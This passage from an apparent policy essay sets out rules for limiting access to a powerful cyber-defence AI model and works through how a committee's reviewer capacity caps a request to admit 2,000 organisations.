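Anthropic and OpenAI already use parts of this scheme, such as published entry conditions. Neither has published enough about its staff to show whether the people who approve access are independent of sales.

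No AI programme is known to have tried six of the rules:

- numerical conditions for widening and narrowing access, fixed before launch
- approvals that expire unless the member shows it still needs them
- a total cap based on reviewers' time
- regular counts of refusals and withdrawals
- an outside audit of who has access and why
- rehearsed withdrawals

Private contracts or internal policies may contain some of the six rules. The auditors promised under the White House accord will mainly examine models, not who has access to them. The evidence for the rules therefore comes from other fields and from arithmetic, and a developer that adopted them would be the first to really test them.

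### What happens to the request for 2,000 organisations

Suppose 600 of the 1,800 new applicants are security firms that want to use the model for clients, and the rest are water and power companies. Model A has met both conditions for widening access. The committee plans a three-month trial of Model B with 50 existing members, and testers expect each trial account to raise two flags a day.

| Rule | Effect on the request |
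| --- | --- |
| Published scope | **Permits** applications from water and power companies. **Blocks** the 600 security firms until the developer decides whether to allow work for clients. |
| Conditions for widening | **Permit** growth with Model A. **Delay** Model B beyond the trial until it has its own three-month record. |
| Approval for a named model | **Blocks** an automatic move of all 200 members to Model B. **Permits** the trial. |
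| Expiry | **Permits** new approvals for twelve months only. |
| Cap | **Blocks** 2,000 organisations. **Permits** at most 38 new ones during the trial. |
| Separate approvers | **Block** places that sales staff had already promised to 40 customers. |
| Published counts | **Permit** the request, but the next figures will show how many applicants the developer refused. |
| Outside audit | **Delays** growth beyond 400 organisations until the next audit. |
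| Appeal | **Permits** refused companies to challenge mistakes. A company that wins gets the next free place, and the cap stays the same. |
| Withdrawal plan | **Delays** the trial, because ending access took six hours in the last drill. |

The limit is 38 new companies because the twelve reviewers can handle only 576 flags a day. The 50 companies in the trial, with 100 accounts, would produce 200 flags a day, and the 150 companies still on Model A would produce 300. That leaves 76 flags, enough for 76 more accounts on Model A, or 38 companies. Even with no new companies, moving all 200 existing members to Model B would produce 800 flags a day, far more than the reviewers could handle.

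To admit 2,000 organisations with Model B, the developer would need 167 reviewers on duty, or 84 if software reliably handled half the reviews. It could hire them during the trial and admit more organisations in steps as they started work. The committee has therefore refused to expand straight to 2,000, but it has told the product team what would change its decision.

A three-month trial could use up much of the head start that Model B gives defenders, because downloadable models catch up within months. The developer could begin the trial before Model B's release, while it is still running its own tests. It could also give companies on the waiting list a scanner that reports flaws without letting users direct the model, or a smaller model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they want critical defenders to have affordable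 models as well. Many of the waiting companies may also lack the staff to use Model B. Ee and Kraprayoon propose paying for engineers to work inside such organisations, and a water company with a long list of unrepaired flaws might gain more from one of those engineers than from two accounts.
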